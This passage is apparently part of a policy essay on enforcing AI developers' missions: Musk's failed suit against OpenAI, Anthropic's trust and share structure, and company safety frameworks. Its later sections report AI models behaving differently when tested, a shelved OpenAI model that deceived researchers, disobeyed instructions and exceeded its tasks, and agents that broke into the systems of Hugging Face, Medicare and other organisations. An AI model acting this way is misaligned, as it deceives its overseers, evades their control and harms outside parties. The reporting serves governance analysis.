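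Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning is good evidence that judges may protect a mission. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, took her to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). The Obsolete Newsletter went further, describing her as stopping just short of an injunction and treating Musk's right to sue as the main doubt. But she accepted his standing for the purposes of the motion and doubted whether his emails had created a trust at all. An attorney general would have been in a better position, because that office can enforce the purposes in a charity's own certificate without proving what one donor intended.

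Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial in the autumn of 2025, but the trial began in April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its recapitalization.

### The evidence that went to trial

In October 2025, OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, that no charitable trust existed, and that he had sued too late (OpenAI, 2025). A judge can do this only if there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. She refused on 15 January 2026, and FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* contains the evidence that persuaded her.

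In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to it, because if they switched to a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there. OpenAI had publicly described the subsidiary's profits as capped, but the cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors reached the cap. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of assets.

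The judge also let the main claim against Microsoft proceed. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought a jury could infer from this and other evidence that Microsoft knew it was helping with a breach. Investors therefore have a reason to check what a mission-driven company has promised its donors before investing in it.

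Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the attached claim against Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers had already moved the competition-law claims to a possible second phase.

### The verdict and the limitation period

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into liability and remedies phases and made the jury's role advisory, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and argument, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge immediately adopted their finding, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

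The limitation period, the time allowed for bringing a claim, was three years for breach of charitable trust and, under the January ruling, two years for unjust enrichment. The period starts when the plaintiff discovers the alleged wrong or has enough information that he should have discovered it. The dates in the judge's January account show why these limits were a problem for Musk.

| Date | Event |
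|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", as he later testified, and stops his quarterly donations of $5 million |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft of the public announcement; Musk asks him to make clear that Musk has no financial interest in the subsidiary |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, for office rent, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
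| August 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim: Musk is too late if he knew, or should have known, before this |
| August 2022 | Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed very little, so he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. In January the judge had thought a reasonable jury might believe him, but the jurors did not.

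According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. They decided that Musk knew, or should have known, the facts he was complaining about by August 2021. They did not decide whether those facts amounted to a breach or whether his donations had created a trust, so the question of the mission remains open. Field (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft failed simply because the trust claim had failed.

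OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, disputes that the outcome was technical. He told WIRED that it was "a substantive one" because Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. The timing counts against Musk, but the verdict form had no question about his motives, and bad motives would not show that OpenAI had kept its promises. Musk said the judge had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years. The discovery rule largely answers this complaint, since the limitations period does not run against a plaintiff who had no way to find out.

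The court dismissed the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that his lawyers were preparing it in late May. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn a factual finding that has evidence behind it, and the date on which Musk should have known is largely a question of fact. Two law professors, Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow legal question. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be further proceedings in Oakland, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The competition claims would not settle the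 matter either, and Swift thinks the testimony about fierce rivalry between AI companies has made them harder to prove.

### Who may sue, and for how long

Musk's case bears on five reasons critics may have for saying that courts cannot enforce an organization's mission: too few people have the right to sue, claims expire, missions are too vague, judges defer to directors, or no available remedy would work. Some of these problems proved less serious than critics suppose.

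Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing because a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. He had standing even though he had given through intermediaries such as donor-advised funds, which are accounts that pass money on to charities. She relied on an influential summary of American trust law and on two California decisions. In *Holt*, trustees of a college of osteopathic medicine sued over its plan to become a conventional medical school, and the state's Supreme Court held in 1964 that an attorney general is not the only person who can enforce a charitable trust. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had paid for a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery sue the university's fundraising foundation. The donor said that the university had not filled the post with a qualified person.

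The judge applied California law, although OpenAI was a Delaware corporation and Delaware does not let donors sue, because OpenAI had its headquarters and main activities in California and had built up its charitable assets there. Other judges do not have to follow her on this, since a district court's ruling binds only the parties to the case.

She was stricter about self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a financial interest. Californian law allows suits over these by the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former director who sued with him, had both been members of OpenAI but no longer were. They had asked the attorney general for authorisation but had no answer by the time of the ruling. Under a rule like this, people who resign or lose their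 seats because they object to what a charity is doing cannot sue unless they do so before they leave.

Standing rules generally limit enforcement by the public, but a donor who attached conditions to a gift can sometimes sue. This exception helps only where a company began as a charity. Anthropic has always raised money from investors, and its stockholders would need to hold the minimum stake that Delaware sets for suits against public benefit corporations.

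Musk lost because he sued too late, and that result depended much more on his own circumstances. Few donors receive the draft terms of a restructuring from the chief executive, and even fewer complain publicly and then wait four years to sue. A donor who had sued in 2020 on the same evidence would have met the deadline.

A fixed filing deadline suits a single event, such as the sale of a charity's building, better than the erosion of a mission, which usually happens in small steps. In 2019 OpenAI could have answered a lawsuit by pointing out that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and that investors' profits were capped. By 2024 it could answer that the change had begun years earlier. California's Government Code gives the attorney general longer, ten years, to sue over a charitable trust, and the verdict against Musk does not determine what that office may do.

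### What a judge can decide

OpenAI also argued that Musk's purpose was too general to create a trust, because he had simply supported the organisation's overall mission. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a charitable purpose can be broad. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" is specific enough, even if the hospital does medical research anyway. She left the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his money for trial.

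The conditions Musk alleged were unusually easy to check. A judge can find out whether an organisation is a nonprofit and whether it publishes its models. It is much harder to judge whether a particular release "benefits all of humanity", and people who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about that. Even the open-source promise was qualified, since OpenAI's certificate said only that it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable". The trial did not show how a court would assess safety. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

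Vague aspirations are therefore hard for courts to apply, but founders can reduce the problem by writing promises that an outsider can check. Breadth also gives a purpose some protection against being replaced outright. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, told the Obsolete Newsletter that a nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct. The March of Dimes could turn to other work because vaccination had all but ended polio, the disease it was founded to fight. No comparable success has made the goal of safe and beneficial AI obsolete.

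Musk's case provides little evidence about how much courts defer to directors. He sued over the terms of a gift and over personal enrichment, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide in either of her main rulings whether OpenAI's board had made a sensible business decision. Conflicted directors get little deference anyway, and Dorff said that those who put their own interests above the public's could be personally liable for the value the charity lost. A plaintiff making that argument would quote Brockman, who wrote in a September 2017 note, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

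Courts' deference to directors remains a serious obstacle when the complaint is that a well-informed board without conflicts of interest released a dangerous model. This is a deliberate limit of courts in general, because judges do not consider themselves better than directors at running companies. It restricts review of the decisions that matter most for safety, where the usual accusation is poor judgment rather than theft.

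### Whether any remedy could work

When a charitable trust is breached, courts can order people to return money, remove those who misused it, and block or reverse a transaction. Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on remedies when the jury returned its verdict, so nobody knows which of these she would have chosen.

An order in March 2025 would have been far easier to carry out than one in May 2026, because OpenAI had not yet restructured and an injunction would have preserved the existing arrangement. It would still have been costly, since the Obsolete Newsletter reports that investors could reclaim $6.6 billion if OpenAI did not convert by October 2026. By the time of the verdict, the recapitalization was complete, two attorneys general had agreed not to object, and the company was valued at $852 billion. Murray and Andhov think a victory for Musk could have "neutered" OpenAI and shaken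 the AI sector. Most judges would hesitate to do that, so a company has an incentive to restructure quickly and raise as much money as possible before trial.

Any court that judges a large transaction after it has closed faces this problem. The remedy is an early injunction, and Musk missed his chance to get one largely through his own carelessness, because he gave $38 million without a written agreement. If he had signed one stating that OpenAI must remain a nonprofit, the judge might well have decided the question she called a "toss-up" in his favour, and she had already said that the balance of hardship would then favour him.

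It is less clear that the remedies Musk sought would have served the mission. Moving $150 billion to the nonprofit would have made it richer without making any model safer, and new executives would have faced the same pressure to raise money. Continuing supervision by the court would have come closest to enforcing a safety mission. American judges have supervised prisons and school districts for years at a time, but a judge overseeing a frontier developer would need technical staff and would have to make decisions within days.

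### What a statute would change

Judges still hear these disputes under a statute. A developer that objects to a fine can challenge it in court, and an official who wants to stop a dangerous practice will often need a court order. If legislation works better than a charter, it must be because it gives judges a clearer duty to apply and makes a public official responsible for bringing the case.

A law could require developers to publish a risk assessment before each major release. The official named in the law could sue without being a donor or a stockholder. Each release would create a new obligation, so a company could not argue that the deadline to sue had passed years ago. The judge would have to decide whether the company published the assessment and whether it contains what the law requires, which is easier than deciding whether the company benefits humanity. The business judgment rule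 does not excuse a company from obeying the law, and the legislature can set penalties in advance.

These advantages depend on how the statute is drafted. A statute that only required developers to act "for the benefit of the public" would leave judges with much the same problem as OpenAI's mission. A duty of "reasonable care" would be somewhat better, because courts have long applied that standard to other industries, but parties could still argue about what is reasonable for a technology this new. Gadinis's proposal would avoid some of that argument by having courts review how a company reached its safety policy.

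The public enforcer also has to be willing to act. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025 and negotiated his own conditions with OpenAI instead. Murray and Andhov conclude from the verdict that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules of nonprofit governance, and Musk, a competitor who sued late and without a written agreement, is a good example. Relying on officials alone is also risky. In *Holt*, California's Supreme Court allowed trustees to sue partly because an attorney general cannot in practice watch over every charity. A legislature worried about an inactive or understaffed enforcer could likewise give some private parties a right to sue, but it would have to decide which ones and how to exclude hostile competitors.

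## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic adopted its safeguards voluntarily, whereas OpenAI negotiated most of its present ones with two attorneys general. Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general supervises its mission, and its founders designed its governance. Private governance should therefore be at least as likely to work at Anthropic as anywhere else in the industry.

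The main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. Outsiders knew little about the trust's rules until Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public. An American company that does this must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing who controls it and what could go wrong. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. Anthropic released its first public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), four days later and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) does not require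 such disclosure, so much of what the public knows about this private arrangement comes from the statutory duty to file a prospectus.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

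Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Because only trustees vote, it is hard for investors to install sympathetic trustees, but trustees who lost interest in the mission could keep reappointing one another unless somebody overruled the trust as a whole.

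Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three fields much better than they cover AI safety. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gave its newest seat to an AI safety researcher. Trustees can take technical advice, but expertise in AI safety helps them know which questions to ask when they judge whether the directors they elected are handling technical risks well.

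The trust's stated purpose is also modest. Anthropic says it exists to help ensure that managers responsibly balance the company's goals as a public benefit corporation, a balance that Delaware's statute already requires. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues.

### Five classes of stock

The trust elects directors through a single share. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

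| Class | Holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
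| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides most matters put to stockholders, including stockholder proposals. The founders hold 50.1% of this vote however many shares Anthropic issues. In practice they have more, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

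Public shareholders can therefore vote on almost everything, but their votes will almost never decide the outcome. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders divided 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1% would divide the same way and the proposal would pass.

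Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors may have little to fear from founders with extra votes, but share prices don't show how well founders protect the public.

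Unusually, the trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills only three. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four choices needs additional approval, so the trust can fill three seats entirely on its own. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions.

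The listing moved power from outside investors to the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as of early October 2026. Holders of common stock had elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected one, and the trust had elected four. Since the listing, the founders have had enough votes to fill all three seats outside the trust's control. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

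A vacancy can also deprive the trust of its board majority. One of the four directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by others. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have been entitled to break the tie. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

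### Who can change the arrangement

In Delaware, the board normally proposes a change to the charter and the stockholders then vote on it. At Anthropic, the trust elects most of the board and the founders hold most of the general vote. Neither the founders nor the trust's directors could remove the public benefit from the charter on their own, but together they could do so without any votes from public investors, unless the charter sets a stricter rule.

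The trust's own share had stronger protection before the listing. loops found that Anthropic could convert the share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any provision for dismantling the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

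Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. So the people who can overrule the trust are largely the people it is supposed to check. One reason to design it this way is that a trust nobody could overrule would be dangerous if its trustees became incompetent or corrupt. Another is that employees know the company's work far better than outside investors do. Jesse Fried's argument that guardians of a mission work better when someone can dismiss them also applies, although he wanted investors to have that power.

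But employees who own shares gain when their company earns more. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had to threaten resignation to bring back Sam Altman. Anthropic's employees could do the same, but if Mowshowitz is right, they and the founders could also defeat the trust with a vote. The trust is therefore most secure in disputes that divide the staff, and weakest when a popular chief executive opposes it.

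The founders' control could end, because the Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also have three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Companies have used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder cannot replace the whole board in one year.

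Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, even if the new holder did not care about the mission. This safeguard is limited because the new holder could elect directors who agreed with it, and Delaware's statute gives directors wide discretion to balance the public benefit against profit.

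### What Anthropic tells investors about mission and profit

A prospectus must warn investors of anything that could reduce their returns, and for Anthropic this includes its mission. The cover page states the directors' duty to balance and refers readers to a section of the risk factors that deals only with governance.

The founders' opening letter gives an example of the mission's commercial cost. Gadinis (2026) recounts that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic also pledges to keep Claude free of advertising.

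Mowshowitz reads the same document as an attempt to sound like a normal company. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take the other steps in the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. That position is reasonable for a company with rivals, but it also supports the argument for statutes, since only a binding rule or an agreement among all the developers could meet Anthropic's condition.

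A stockholder who complains that Anthropic delayed a profitable model will find it hard to claim that nobody warned him. But warning investors that the board may put the mission first does not oblige the board to do so. If Anthropic released the next such model early, the founders' letter would make the decision embarrassing but would not make it a breach of the directors' duties.

Some other warnings concern safety directly, and Gadinis lists three: Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover all the ways customers use the models, and the company may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These admissions are useful to the public, and a company that sells no shares to the public would have no duty to make them.

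### Who could sue over the public benefit

The listing greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit and mission. Section 367 of the Delaware Code normally requires plaintiffs to own 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares, which would be worth $10 billion in an unlisted company valued at $500 billion. In a large listed company, $2 million of stock is enough.

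Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At that price, a holding needs 24,097 shares to be worth $2 million. Reuters gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion, so 2% of the company would have been worth about $30 billion, or 15,000 times as much. Section 367 does not present the $2 million and 2% figures as defaults that companies can vary in their charters, so a plaintiff can start from the statutory rule.

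Suppose a pension fund bought 25,000 shares at the offer price, for $2,075,000. Some months later it comes to believe that the directors rushed out a dangerous model to meet a revenue target. Its case would have to pass several tests:

1. The fund's shares must be worth at least $2 million on the day it sues, which requires a price of $80 or more. If news of the danger had pushed the price down to $60, the fund would hold only $1.5 million of stock and would need more shares or another plaintiff.
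2. If it sues on Anthropic's behalf, it cannot challenge anything the directors decided before it invested.
3. It must get past section 365(b), which protects informed, disinterested and rational decisions.

The third test is by far the hardest, because most of Anthropic's directors come from outside the company and could probably document that they considered the risks. A fund that instead wanted a faster release and more profit would qualify to sue on the same terms and face the same obstacle. The listing has made lawsuits more likely but no easier to win.

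Under the ownership rule, each founder could easily qualify, with Class A shares worth about $20 billion. So could Amazon and Google, which have no general vote but own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner's figures from the final prospectus. Oddly, the trust could not, at least through its own share, which is one among billions and has no claim on profits. If the trustees thought the directors had betrayed the mission, they would have to replace the directors rather than ask a court to correct them.

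### Protection for the mission, or power for its founders

Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic can say no when money and mission conflict. The best argument for the structure is that investors cannot veto the mission. A board that expects investors to remove it for a costly delay has a reason not to delay, but most of Anthropic's directors do not have that fear. As Gadinis describes the argument, they could endure a fall in the share price.

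Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Gadinis pointed to Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to illustrate how profit and the public good can conflict. Twitter's directors accepted Musk's price and sued him when he tried to withdraw. Anthropic's directors would be free to refuse a similar offer because the *Drakes Landing* ruling freed directors of public benefit corporations from any duty to seek the highest price. A bidder also could not win a stockholder vote if the founders united against it.

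The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive, although each would still keep about $4 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also moved about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund that could pay for a great deal of charitable work. But the fund is poor evidence of how Anthropic will handle risk, because a company that gives away shares can still be careless with its models.

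Anthropic's record is better evidence. The company held back its most capable model and clashed with the federal government to keep a policy against the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These decisions suggest that its leaders will accept losses for their principles. They are weaker evidence about the trust, because the leaders themselves favoured them. A safeguard like the trust matters when the people in charge want to do the wrong thing, and there is no public case of the trust overruling Anthropic's leaders.

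Critics mainly object that the structure depends on the founders remaining trustworthy. Seven people, including Anthropic's chief executive and its president, control the general vote. Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. She will therefore learn of new trustees before they take office and help select the directors who supervise her and her brother, the chief executive. Advance notice does not let her veto trustees, and the trust makes its own choice for its four board seats, but this oversight is less separate from the executives than the word "independent" suggests.

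Directors who are insulated from shareholders still face other commercial pressures, including the need to pay suppliers. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Amazon and Google have no general voting rights, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their money, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence of a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic.

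Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to choose how to measure its benefit to humanity, and Delaware's statute allows this. Anthropic could point to medical discoveries, safety research or the size of its charitable fund, and no outsider could prove that it had picked the wrong measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The delayed model was one such test, but Anthropic was then a private company. A public company must report its results every quarter, and its employees can see the value of their shares change daily.

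In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than stockholders, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. Anthropic's share classes help by keeping investors from undoing the commitment, but they do not ensure that the founders keep it or that the trustees find out if the founders stop.

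Gadinis credits Anthropic with writing careful rules and explaining how it applies them, but he considers monitoring the weakest part of the design. He notes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic is working to develop an evaluator, and it has a commercial reason to do so because customers such as banks, insurers and drugmakers pay for a model they can trust. That incentive is stronger for faults that customers would notice than for dangers to everyone else. The trustees can remove a majority of the board, but they need to know when to do it. An outside audit required by law would give them information that Anthropic's managers had not selected.

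## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

Charters and trusts determine who governs a developer, but not which models are too dangerous to train or release. For that, developers rely on a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many other AI companies promised to write one, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six more that had made the promise but published no framework.

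### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in five steps. The examples come from Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

1. The framework defines two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.
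2. Staff test the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra discovered and used two unknown ones along the way. OpenAI rated it Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.
3. Staff add safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. It refused 91.5% of such requests in OpenAI's tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
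4. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can reverse it.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the tests, and decided which results were sufficient. An outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have led to a different decision.

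A company can also follow its framework faithfully and still lose control of a model because a threshold is in the wrong place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, so the framework's requirement for safeguards during development did not apply to them. Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, played no part in the attack. OpenAI monitored the training it considered riskiest but, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges, not every run in which models used tools.

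A framework is much easier to change than a charter because stockholders don't have to vote on the change. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust about them. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document". On 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, the company announced that it would revise the framework to cover training more fully. That revision should make the policy stricter, but a company could loosen its policy just as easily.

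### How much the policies promise

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher graded each criterion, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, for example, is the average of its scores for the four groups: 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%.

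| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

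The governance scores matter most for the argument that companies can govern themselves. Ten of the twelve frameworks explain reasonably well how the company decides whether a model goes ahead, but they are much weaker on who could challenge that decision. Only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for the policy, and seven frameworks do not mention internal audit at all. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, but its management can decide without the group. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the reports of outside evaluators.

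These grades measure what companies have written rather than what they do, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly and a careless one can score well by promising a lot. xAI, for instance, had promised to share its evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The standard is also deliberately demanding, since it draws on practices that nuclear power had decades to develop.

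A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54% (last row of the table), three times the median, so it is at least possible to write much stronger promises. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and airlines have long used risk officers and auditors. In risk analysis, the same company would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. A legislature could therefore require an internal audit more confidently than it could set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

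### Decisions that cost the company something

The best evidence for self-government is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it was shelving the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks.

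OpenAI had also slowed down in August, stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

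These decisions are important because OpenAI gave up time and revenue when no regulator had publicly ordered it to. But they came after the Hugging Face attack, when attorneys general were already taking an interest, so fear of the law may have strengthened the company's resolve. The sacrifice was also limited, since OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). No frontier developer is yet known to have given up a year's lead to follow its own framework.

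OpenAI has also published embarrassing information. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic seems to have followed its example. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out, and OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it admitted to California's attorney general.

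### A late warning and three dismissals

One of those agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

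OpenAI may have delayed partly out of ignorance, since its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. But if they learned of the Medicare breach in that audit, OpenAI still waited more than a month to tell the people whose system its agent had entered. OpenAI's framework gave those people little to rely on. Stelling and colleagues scored it at 10% for information sharing because it mentioned working with governments but did not specify what OpenAI would tell them.

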